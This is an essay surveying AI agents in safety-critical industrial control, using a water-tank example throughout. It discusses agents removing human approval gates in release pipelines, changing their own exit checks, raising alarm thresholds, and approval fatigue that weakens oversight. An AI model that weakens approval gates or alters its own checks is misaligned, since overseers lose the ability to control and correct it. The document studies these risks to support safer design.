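### Checking only the output

Arguably, an agent needs no qualification if people verify everything it produces. Aviation does something similar with compilers. According to the FAA study, developers do not qualify the compiler. They keep the generated source code simple and run the compiler with the same settings on hand-written code that they have tested completely. For the most critical software, they must also account for machine instructions that they can't trace back to the source code.

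Mandl and colleagues turn this reply into a procedure. The agent may use any approach within a bounded space, but its result counts only if it passes an exit check. People set the check before the run, and the agent must not be able to change it. In their example, an agent adds validation of international bank account numbers to a payment program. The exit check has seven conditions, including that existing tests still pass, the agent adds no unapproved library and the acceptance tests remain unchanged. Of three hypothetical runs, two pass with different code and one fails because it uses an unapproved library. But neither the requirement nor the tests cover account numbers with lower-case letters, so two programs that pass could treat such numbers differently.

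Agents differ from compilers because of this gap. A compiler's output can be checked completely against the source code, which specifies the pump rate at every volume, but an agent's output can be checked only against the requirements. The requirements can't be used to check the agent's decisions, which by the first test above are choices that the requirements left open. Suppose nobody specified what the pump should do when the gauge stops reporting. One agent's code keeps the last pump rate, another's stops the pump, and both pass every test.

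A partial remedy is to check the consequences of the choice. If a verifier can prove that the volume never exceeds 90 under either program, whatever the inlet and the gauge do, then both are acceptable as far as overflow is concerned. The proof would not cover a pump that runs dry unless someone had also thought to check for that.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* shows that such checks can work on small controllers. None of the 30 single attempts satisfied all three of its formal verifiers. When the language model received the verifiers' error reports and tried again, all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the language model received only the errors from compiling the code and extracting a model from it, and all 15 ended with code that failed at least one verifier. The experiment also needed an audit for trivially true conditions, which a verifier passes without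 proving anything.

Those verifiers examine formal models that software translates from the Java. The translation is not yet qualified, so the paper offers its results as evidence for a human engineer to review. Output checking thus moves the burden from the program that writes the code to the one that checks it. This is usually worthwhile, because a checker can be an ordinary deterministic program. It can also check code from any source, as *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that applied one toolchain to code from engineers and from LLMs.

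A weak checker is easy to mistake for a strong one. Generated C code scored better on AUMOVIO's rules than production code written by the company's own engineers. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the kind of code their checkers score highly, and don't claim that the generated code is better. The checkers only match patterns in the text and can't track how data moves through a program.

Some regulators reject output-only verification on principle. A report published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, treats it as widely accepted that assessing safety-critical software must cover the quality of the specification and design process as well as verification and testing of the finished code. This objection is strong when the software is checked by tests, which cover only a small part of what a program can do. It is weaker when the software is proved to meet its requirements, although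 people must still have written the right requirements.

Output checking also works only if the output can wait to be checked. New code can sit in a repository for a week, but a command to close the inlet has to take effect within minutes. Mandl and colleagues accept that irreversible actions need control before they happen. The approach also fails if the agent can change the check.

### Who may change the release process

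That last possibility is the subject of Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*. They examined research prototypes and commercial products that put agents into release pipelines, the automated sequences that build, test and deploy software. They distinguish two kinds of authority. On the data plane, an agent intervenes locally in one run of the pipeline, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a test. On the control plane, it changes the pipeline itself, including the rules for deployment and the points where a person has to approve. ("Control" here refers to the release process, not to the plant.)

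An agent that rewrites the tank's pump rule acts on the data plane. If it removes the step in which an engineer approves new pump rules, it acts on the control plane. That single change can turn all its later proposals about the pump into decisions, because they can take effect without further human action.

Barnes and colleagues found that deployed agents have limited autonomy. An agent typically diagnoses a failed build, writes a patch and submits it for a person to review. None of the publicly documented systems they examined could change deployment policies or approval gates without human approval. These systems rely on permissions and reviews for safety, and none used formal verification of the agent's behaviour.

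The study covers selected examples of general software development and relies partly on vendors' documentation, which Barnes and colleagues acknowledge may reflect marketing. It can't rule out that some company gives its internal agents more authority. Barnes and colleagues also expect pressure to move the boundary. A company might let an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, and later adjust the thresholds for deployment, with each step looking reasonable at the time. Reviewers may meanwhile trust the agent's patches too readily, in which case human review would continue but provide little control.

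For software that runs on physical equipment, *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) proposes a firmer boundary. Agents may help with drivers and test equipment, but must not bypass the gates for timing, communication protocols, safety or hardware-in-the-loop testing. No experiment supports this proposed way of organising the work, but the limit is sensible because those gates can catch coding mistakes before they affect the physical process.

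### Linking engineering agents with operating agents

The agents in these pipelines work on code, and other agents may monitor the plant that runs it. FFG's *BEAM* (2026), an entry in the database of Austria's research funding agency, describes a project to connect the two. The University of Vienna and Siemens Austria are collaborating on it from April 2026 to March 2029, with €357,332 in funding. The entry reports no results, but it describes plans for partially autonomous agents that would support both the development and the operation of cyber-physical systems, with feedback in both directions. The engineering agents would be proactive, observing developers at work and plugging into their editors and release pipelines. The project also plans methods for capturing people's goals and checking that the agents have understood them. The entry describes this approach as going far beyond today's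 "tool-centric automation".

With such a link, an operating agent for the tank might notice from the flow meter that the pump is wearing out and report this to an engineering agent, which would write new code that throttles the inlet at 82. The engineering agent would test the code on the digital twin, and the pipeline would deploy it. The operating agent would then watch the result and report back. A correction that used to wait for the next maintenance meeting could be in place within the hour.

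Two linked agents can make a decision together even if neither makes one alone. Here, the operating agent only reports and the engineering agent only proposes. If an engineer reads the proposal and can refuse it, the third test fails as before. But if the pipeline accepts the operating agent's confirmation as approval, the number 82 reaches the PLC without any human action, even though each agent has stayed within its permissions. The three tests therefore have to cover the whole chain of linked agents.

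The link can also take an engineering agent outside the rules for tools. The IEC 61508 tool classes, T1 to T3, are for tools that cannot directly influence a safety-related system while it runs. The standard treats a tool that can as part of the system. If the engineering agent could send new code to the safety PLC on the tank's shut-off valve while the tank was in use, its owner would have to show that the agent met the requirements for safety-related software, which is much harder than qualifying a compiler.

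## Human control: its degrees and the case for keeping it

People and machines can share control in many ways, although any given choice either needs a further human act to take effect or does not. Engineers were ranking these arrangements by degree of human control long before language models existed.

### Scales of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a standard on human factors, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. The best-known scale for it comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, in roughly this form:

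| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one | Accept or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Correct the result |
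| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask, then correct the result |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it chooses to | Correct what it reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Nothing |

At level 5 a person approves each action, and at level 6 a person supervises and can veto actions. From level 7 up, no person takes part in the decision itself.

Approval and a veto have different results when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the tank's pump stops and an agent proposes to close the inlet. If the agent needs approval and the operator is on the phone, the inlet stays open. If the agent instead announces that it will close the inlet in 30 seconds unless somebody objects, the inlet closes and the tank is safe. When nobody responds to a proposed new version of the pump rule, it is usually safer to keep the old code, so approval suits that decision better.

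Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a job into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single level for the whole job may not show which stages are automated. Suppose an LLM agent wrongly summarises 40 alarms as "gauge fault, no action needed", and the operator therefore leaves the inlet open. The operator chose the action, but relied on the agent's analysis.

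For AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose five levels based on how much of a program's flow the model determines:

1. A simple processor has no effect on what the program does next.
2. A router picks between branches that developers wrote.
3. A tool-calling model chooses a function and its inputs.
4. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but people still determine which functions exist.
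5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

This scale leaves out whether anyone approves the agent's actions and what those actions can affect. An agent that writes and runs code inside a simulator of the tank is at the top of the scale. An unsupervised multi-step agent with a "set pump speed" tool is one level lower, but only the second agent can spill water. Describing an agent's position therefore requires both scales and a list of what it is authorized to change.

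Scales like these describe systems better than they predict how people will behave. In a reply to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to real operating environments.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. States broadly agreed that people should keep control of the critical functions, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer two necessary conditions:

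- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person has to understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear responsibility for it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly separates photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, the pump rule tracks the gauge reading rather than the water, which matters only if the gauge sticks.

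The system also has to respond to people's reasons. Suppose the tank's limit of 90 cubic metres keeps spills off the walkway underneath. If a repair crew were working there, the operators would want a lower limit, and a system under meaningful control would have some way to take account of that. A switch that lets the crew lock the inlet shut might be enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with the example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The default policy in split-second emergencies is for pilots to defer to the system, although they can override it. If a pilot could have checked beforehand whether the equipment would allow the right response but did not, the pilot may be responsible for a later collision. If the pilot did everything reasonable, responsibility may instead lie with a designer or mechanic.

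Under this account, control doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The tank's float switch can meet both conditions even though nobody is involved when it trips, if the engineers chose 90 for good reasons and understand how the relay can fail. But an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop without being in control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* adds that such a person can still be legally liable.

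The account doesn't settle whose reasons count, and a system can satisfy both its conditions while serving bad goals, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. *Meaningful human control* (2021) points out that the conditions are high-level requirements, and that nobody had yet specified the general system properties that would put them into practice.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the conditions to agents and finds that a system can perfectly track proximal reasons (those close to the action, such as an instruction) while failing to track distal ones (the broader aims behind the action). Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop the tank's nuisance alarms, and the agent raises the alarm threshold from 85 to 95. The agent has done what the operator asked, but the alarm now sounds only after the water has passed the safe limit.

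### What an overseer needs

People need time, information, competence and the power to intervene if they are to understand, stop and correct a system's decisions soon enough to make a difference. A lack of any one of these can make the others useless.

Approval requests often provide too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script. An operator at the tank would learn much more from "close the inlet because the pump has stopped and the volume is 84" than from "write 0 to register 12".

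A competent operator knows the plant's current state as well as how it works. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reports that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information.

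People should be able to intervene without relying on the system they might need to stop. If the agent's software crashed, a hand valve on the tank's inlet or a stop button on its own circuit would still work, but a "pause" command that the software has to process would not.

The time available can be worked out for the tank. Suppose the pump stops when the volume is 80 and the inlet is fully open, and that the inlet valve takes a minute to close. The inflow falls steadily from 2 cubic metres a minute to zero as the valve closes, so one more cubic metre enters during that minute. If the valve starts to move *d* minutes after the failure, then:

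final volume = 80 + 2*d* + 1

To keep the volume at or below 90, the valve has to start closing within 4.5 minutes. Here are five arrangements, with times in minutes:

| Arrangement | Alarm sounds after | Noticing and deciding | Reaching the valve | Valve starts to close after | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow alarm, remote-controlled valve | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 85 |
| Level alarm at 85, remote-controlled valve | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 89 |
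| Level alarm at 88, remote-controlled valve | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 92 |
| Level alarm at 85, hand valve | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 95 |
| Flow alarm, agent's request waits for approval | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 92 |

With the alarm at 88, the operator has half a minute to notice it, work out what is wrong and act. With the hand valve, the alarm and the walk alone take 5.5 minutes, so even an expert who diagnosed the fault instantly would be too late. In the last arrangement, the agent finds the fault quickly, but its request waits 4 minutes behind 12 others that take 20 seconds each, and the operator then spends another minute on it. The water passes the limit in all three arrangements, including the last, where the operator has firm control on paper because nothing happens without their approval.

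Bainbridge's rule is that people can shut a process down manually if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. She says nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Closing the tank's inlet is a good example because the operator doesn't need to know why the pump stopped. The operator can close it within four minutes and then spend half an hour finding the cause.

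### How oversight decays

Those timings assume an alert operator, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes an alert operator less likely. Designers automate a process because the computer does it better, then ask the operator to check the computer and take over when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something is wrong and controlling the plant takes more skill than usual.

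Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the tank's pump wears until it delivers only 80 per cent of what the PLC commands. With the inlet fully open, the volume settles at 81, where the pump rule commands 2.5 cubic metres a minute and the pump delivers 2. If the controller also has an integral term, the volume returns to exactly 80. An operator watching the level would see nothing wrong until the pump could no longer keep up.

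The central claim of *Ironies of Automation* doesn't depend on the type of automation, though the paper argues from other people's studies rather than its own experiment and describes control rooms of more than 40 years ago. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the claim to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals, approve actions, judge results and foresee consequences while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. They are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

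In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. They recommend interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important points, rotating overseers before they tire, and practice that preserves overseers' skills. They describe some of their evidence as initial, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

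*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A similar interface could be dangerous in a control room if it made operators more confident without making them more accurate.

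*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge. Some reports evidently involved both problems. Because every report describes damage, the figures don't measure how often review prevents it.

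This habit of approving without reading is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two hypothetical guard programs, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. After 300 harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too. A stricter approval policy can therefore make a system less safe. In the same paper, reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even fresh, attentive reviewers would approve some actions that others would stop.

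*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure gets past reviewers. A plant's lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence that its reviewers are still paying attention.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent and stopping it when necessary, which could be a sensible use of limited attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that research on what users do in real settings is only beginning. Nearly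 all the recent evidence also concerns software and office tasks, whereas a plant operator has physical instruments and more training but may have much less time.

### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work. They placed each of 1,535 answers from 448 people on a five-level scale, according to the most automation the respondent would accept. In 74 per cent of the answers, respondents would accept at most AI-produced work that takes effect only after a developer signs it off. In another 10 per cent, they would let AI decide and act with an optional veto, and in 16 per cent they would accept full automation.

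Three language models classified the free-text answers by fixed rules and a majority vote, and human coders agreed closely with the result on a sample. The scale's "veto" includes overriding the AI afterwards. This is reasonable for code, because a developer can restore the old version, but at the tank a veto is useful only before the water spills.

Compared with coding, developers were more willing to delegate testing and security work and less willing to delegate design and planning. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work. But the odds that developers would give up required sign-off rose by about 20 per cent with each standard deviation increase in how mentally demanding the task was. This should worry plant designers, because mistakes may also be hardest to spot in demanding work.

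The measured factors explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49 per cent, so the answers depended heavily on who was asked. The survey measures what developers at one company find acceptable, not which arrangement is safest. For a physical system, approval rules should be based on deadlines like the tank's 4.5 minutes and on what an error could damage, rather than on each engineer's preference.

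### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further than asking for oversight and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people hand over to it.
2. The more control people hand over, the greater the risks to people.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override the control that remains.
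4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit, and partly autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Human judgement can catch serious errors that automated systems make.
6. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The first premise is close to a definition. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy rise, while for values such as efficiency both benefits and risks grow. They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and did not measure accident rates.

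The second premise is false as a claim about all machines, since giving a float switch control of a tank's shut-off valve makes overflow less likely. The premise is more plausible for agents that choose their own steps, because steps that each look safe can combine in harmful ways. For example, an agent might slow the pump to save electricity and later open the inlet to refill the tank. A reviewer would approve each step, but together they could make the tank overflow.

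The third premise depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues include them in their definition of full autonomy, but the top level of their scale covers any model that creates and runs new code, as many coding agents now do. The premise is hard to deny if it keeps those words, but it then applies to fewer systems. Without them, it also covers agents that can run code only in a sealed simulator and so cannot override anything at the plant.

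For the fourth premise, they consider the reply that fully autonomous general intelligence could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. However, the 2026 paper, which shares two authors with this one, makes the premise harder to defend. If overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them, partly autonomous agents are less safe than they look. The later paper proposes supporting the overseers better, but someone else could use the same evidence to argue for removing them.

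The fifth premise rests on an example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows that people can catch a false alarm when they have enough time and a second source of information. The operator with 12 requests in the queue has neither. The example also can't show how often people catch errors compared with how often they cause them.

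### Reasons to let agents act alone

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for building systems that decide for themselves. Some systems work in places where direct human control is infeasible, such as the deep sea, space or a contaminated site. Others face events too fast or too complex for people, as in collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. Autonomous systems are also sometimes much cheaper than crewed ones.

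Even the tank is expensive to monitor. Watching it around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees, to catch a pump failure that might happen once a year. Given Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, they would probably not be paying attention when it happened. But automation saves less than it seems to if the remaining operators are to stay competent. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

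Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, makes the most detailed case that an agent has to act alone. The agent, which came out of a NATO research project, runs on the computers of a vehicle or machine, looks for malware, and responds to it. Kott gives three reasons. Attackers can take control of a moving car or an aircraft, and the response may have to come within seconds. Human experts are scarce, and few machines will have one on board. Sophisticated malware may also begin by cutting or faking the link to a remote control centre, so an agent that had to wait for approval might never receive it, or might receive it from the attacker.

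Kott accepts that the agent could delete important data or break the computer it is defending. The book's overview describes it as a robot that "by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He says users have to weigh this risk against the losses if the agent does nothing. Suppose *p* is the probability that an attack is real, *L* is the loss that the agent's response would prevent if it is, and *H* is the harm the response does. Acting makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *H*. Asking a person first is worthwhile only if the person's better judgement prevents more damage than the delay causes.

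In a cyber-physical system, *H* depends on the state of the plant. Suppose an agent detects signs that malware has altered the tank's pump code. Restarting the PLC from a clean copy would stop the pump for 2 minutes, and with the inlet fully open, the tank would gain 4 cubic metres of water in that time. A volume of 80 would rise to 84, which is harmless, but a volume of 87 would rise to 91. Without data on the water, a cyber-defence agent could cause the accident it was trying to prevent, however well it detects malware.

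Kott also argues that a human supervisor who could step in at any moment would probably make things worse. He compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car who has hardly driven for months and grabs the wheel when a pedestrian appears. He argues that the odds are even worse in cyber-defence, because events happen faster and there is more information. He offers no measurements, but his argument agrees with Bainbridge's account of lost skills.

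People still influence Kott's agent by setting its goals, rules and tests before it starts work, and by later reviewing its behaviour and adjusting its constraints without interrupting it. Dennis and colleagues do part of this in advance by using model checking, an exhaustive search through a program's possible runs, to verify that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. The guarantee doesn't cover the effects of those choices, so if a gauge were stuck at 80, an agent could meet the guarantee while the tank overflowed.

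Kott's case conflicts less with Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion than it seems to. His agent chooses from a set of responses under explicit rules and takes destructive action only on the computer where it resides. If it follows those rules, it needn't be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, even when nobody approves its actions. His argument is a reason not to require human approval for every response, but it doesn't support letting an agent write and run arbitrary code.

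### Slow plants and fast plants

How well the premises hold depends on whether people can notice a problem, diagnose it and act before harm occurs. In a slow plant they can do so with time to spare, but in a fast plant even the most skilled people can't. The tank can be slow or fast, depending on its alarm and valve.

For slow plants, all five premises hold reasonably well for LLM agents, if the third is limited to agents that can escape their constraints. Waiting for approval does little harm, so acting without it brings little benefit, and people have time to judge each request. If the tank took five hours to reach its limit, an operator could inspect the pump and phone a colleague before approving anything. The fifth premise is the most likely to fail, because slow plants are dull to supervise, so operators' attention fades and approvals become routine. It holds only if requests are few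 and informative, and if operators regularly practise running the plant.

For fast plants, the first premise remains true but matters less, since nobody was controlling them second by second anyway. The second fails for simple protective devices but still applies to agents with broad authority. The fifth fails for decisions during an emergency, but people can still exercise judgement when they design the system and when they review what it did.

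The third premise doesn't depend on the plant's speed, because even in a fast plant, new control code can nearly always wait for review while the old code keeps running. The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Acting without approval has a clear benefit in a fast plant, but a float switch or an agent with a short list of permitted actions can usually provide that benefit.

The difficult case is a fast plant under an attack that none of the prepared responses can stop. An agent that could write a new response within seconds might prevent an accident, a benefit that would contradict the fourth premise. The owner would have to weigh that benefit against the harm the agent could do with the same freedom on all the days without an attack. A separate shut-off that neither the attacker nor the agent can alter would often make this choice unnecessary, but using it would stop the plant.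 Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, can't simply stop, and the case for a more capable agent is strongest for them.

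## Agents that design and program physical systems

A mistake in an agent's control code does no physical damage if a check finds it before the code reaches the plant. Agents that write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) now run several checks themselves, and researchers have begun to measure how many errors those checks miss.

### From a requirement to a checked program

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to add a rule to the tank's PLC. The rule should close the inlet when the volume passes 85 cubic metres or the gauge fails, and reopen it once the gauge works and the volume is below 82.

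The agent starts by reading about the plant. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up the existing project's variable names and the interfaces of its ready-made code blocks, then edits only the part it was asked to change. The agent in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) also searches the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its hardware configuration and the programs already running on it. For the tank, the agent would learn from these documents which name the gauge reading has in the PLC, and whether a "true" signal opens or closes the inlet valve.

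The agent then drafts the rule, usually in Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs:

`IF volume > 85 OR gauge_fault THEN inlet_open := FALSE; END_IF;`

A PLC keeps the values of its variables from one cycle to the next, so this draft closes the inlet when it should but never opens it again. With no more water coming in, the pump would drain the tank until the pump rule stops it at 76 cubic metres.

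Next, the SemaPLC agent reviews the draft against a checklist the developers wrote. The checklist covers whether each comparison should include the boundary value, what happens when a condition is false, and which values persist between cycles. A careful review would find the missing line, but the same language model writes and reviews the draft.

Next, the compiler rejects misspelt names, mismatched data types and code that doesn't fit the rest of the project, though it would accept the draft above. The agent fixes the earliest error first, because it often causes later ones.

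Some agents also use a model checker. A person or the agent writes a property such as "whenever the volume is above 85, the inlet is closed", and the checker searches for a run that violates it. The particle physics laboratory CERN developed such a tool for its own PLCs, whose faults could damage property or injure people. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, describe it as a step beyond testing, the traditional method. The faulty draft satisfies the example property because its inlet never reopens and so is closed whenever the volume is above 85. A second property about reopening is needed to expose the fault.

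SemaPLC then loads a test copy into a running PLC environment, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with those the requirement implies. Forcing the volume to 86 and then to 81 would show that the inlet stays shut. A more realistic test connects the program to a simulated plant, so closing the inlet lowers the simulated volume.

If a check fails, the agent receives the details and revises the code. SemaPLC allows two repairs per check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, because even a small change can break something that worked. An ordinary program compares the agent's reported passes with the log and decides whether the work is finished. The agent can't overrule it. If the repairs run out, the engineer gets an incomplete result and a list of unresolved checks.

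Kersting and Benndorf divide the handover into four levels: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the PLC. The engineer starts each compilation and must confirm each loading. Because the engineer can refuse the code, the agent makes no decision that affects the system.

### Two years of scores

LLM4PLC, from 2024, was an early system of this kind. According to Kersting and Benndorf, feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and formal verification, along with user guidance, raised its success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47 to 72 per cent. Agents4PLC followed later that year and divided the work among several specialised agents, without user guidance. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable code for 68 per cent of 16 easy tasks and 42 per cent of 7 medium ones.

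The Agents4PLC benchmark now has 117 tasks, each requiring one self-contained piece of PLC code. PLC engineers who audited it for Tu and colleagues found defects in the marking criteria of 43 tasks, including wrong constants and properties that were true of any program. Tu and colleagues revised 53 tasks in all. Scores on the original version therefore partly reflect these errors.

They then compared SemaPLC with three earlier systems, using seven language models. On the 117 tasks, a program passed if a model checker could prove at least 80 per cent of its properties, so with about five properties per task, a program could violate one and still pass. Another 65 tasks, adapted from descriptions of ten industrial plants, required code that worked inside an existing project. Each program's score on these was the share of its output signals that matched those of a reference program in up to six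 scenarios, and code that didn't run scored zero.

| System | 117 separate tasks, mean of seven models (%) | 65 project tasks, mean of seven models | 65 project tasks, GPT-5.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2 | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9 | 30.3 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

SemaPLC's large average lead on the project tasks comes mostly from its results with weaker models. With GPT-5.5 it leads by less than two points, and since Tu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, that lead could be due to chance.

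The researchers added the checks one at a time with one of the cheaper models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The project score was 23.1 when the agent only wrote code, 30.3 with the checklist review, 43.7 when the compiler was added, and 54.1 when test runs were added as well. The amount of text the model processed nearly quadrupled.

In one of the project tasks, from a coking refinery, the controller had to use a value of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test run that forced the flow low exposed the error, and the agent corrected it.

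Even with every check switched on, 24 per cent of the output comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a wrong value. Most of these errors occurred when a reading was outside its normal limits. This may be partly because the tests contain many such scenarios, but those are the situations in which a plant relies most on its control code. The scores also exclude alarm and fault signals.

Tu and colleagues, who work mainly at the manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA, have built SemaPLC into KUKA's engineering software. Several internal projects reported an average saving of 45 per cent in PLC development time, for work that typically takes a person about a month. The reports describe no control group, so the figure is best read as the companies' own estimate.

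### Code that compiles and still drives the plant wrongly

A PLC program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then raise a lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are valid and in the right order, so a compiler would not report an error. The program should have waited for the sensor to confirm the grip.

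*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to catch such failures. It has 100 tasks, each with a simulated plant that responds to the program's commands and sends sensor readings back to it. Varying the starting state and equipment speed gives 473 test cases. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state in time, and the benchmark records breaches of safety rules separately.

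Given one attempt and no tools, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of both easy and medium cases but 25 per cent of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment or space. On the hard tasks, its programs broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of the motion-control cases that ran and 32 per cent of the material-handling cases. Doubling the final deadline barely improved the results of any of the six models tested, so most of the failures weren't just due to slow programs.

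Kim and colleagues also tested adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, all running on GPT-5.5. These succeeded in 53 to 63 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a single unaided attempt, and the differences could be due to chance. The result is consistent with tests by SemaPLC's own developers, in which it had only a small lead with GPT-5.5. However, none of the systems received feedback from the simulated plant while repairing code. Such feedback might have helped more than the checks they had.

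One Agents4PLC program passed model checking but failed every test case. It was supposed to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor called X22 came on once the receiver had the workpiece. The agent treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so its code waited for X22 before opening the gripper. Because X22 could come on only after the gripper opened, nothing moved.

The agent had also written the properties for the model checker, and they contained the same misreading. The checker had no model of the plant and let the sensors take any value at any time, so it checked runs in which X22 came on by itself, which the real equipment could never produce.

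### What each check catches and misses

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Misspelt signals, wrong data types, code that doesn't fit the project | A minus sign in place of a plus in the pump rule |
| Model checker | Any run that breaks a stated property, however rare | Properties nobody stated, and programs it can't translate or finish checking |
| Run with forced inputs | Wrong outputs in the situations tried | Other situations, and what the outputs do to the plant |
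| Simulated plant | Commands that come too early, or wait for something that can't happen | Anything the plant model leaves out or gets wrong |
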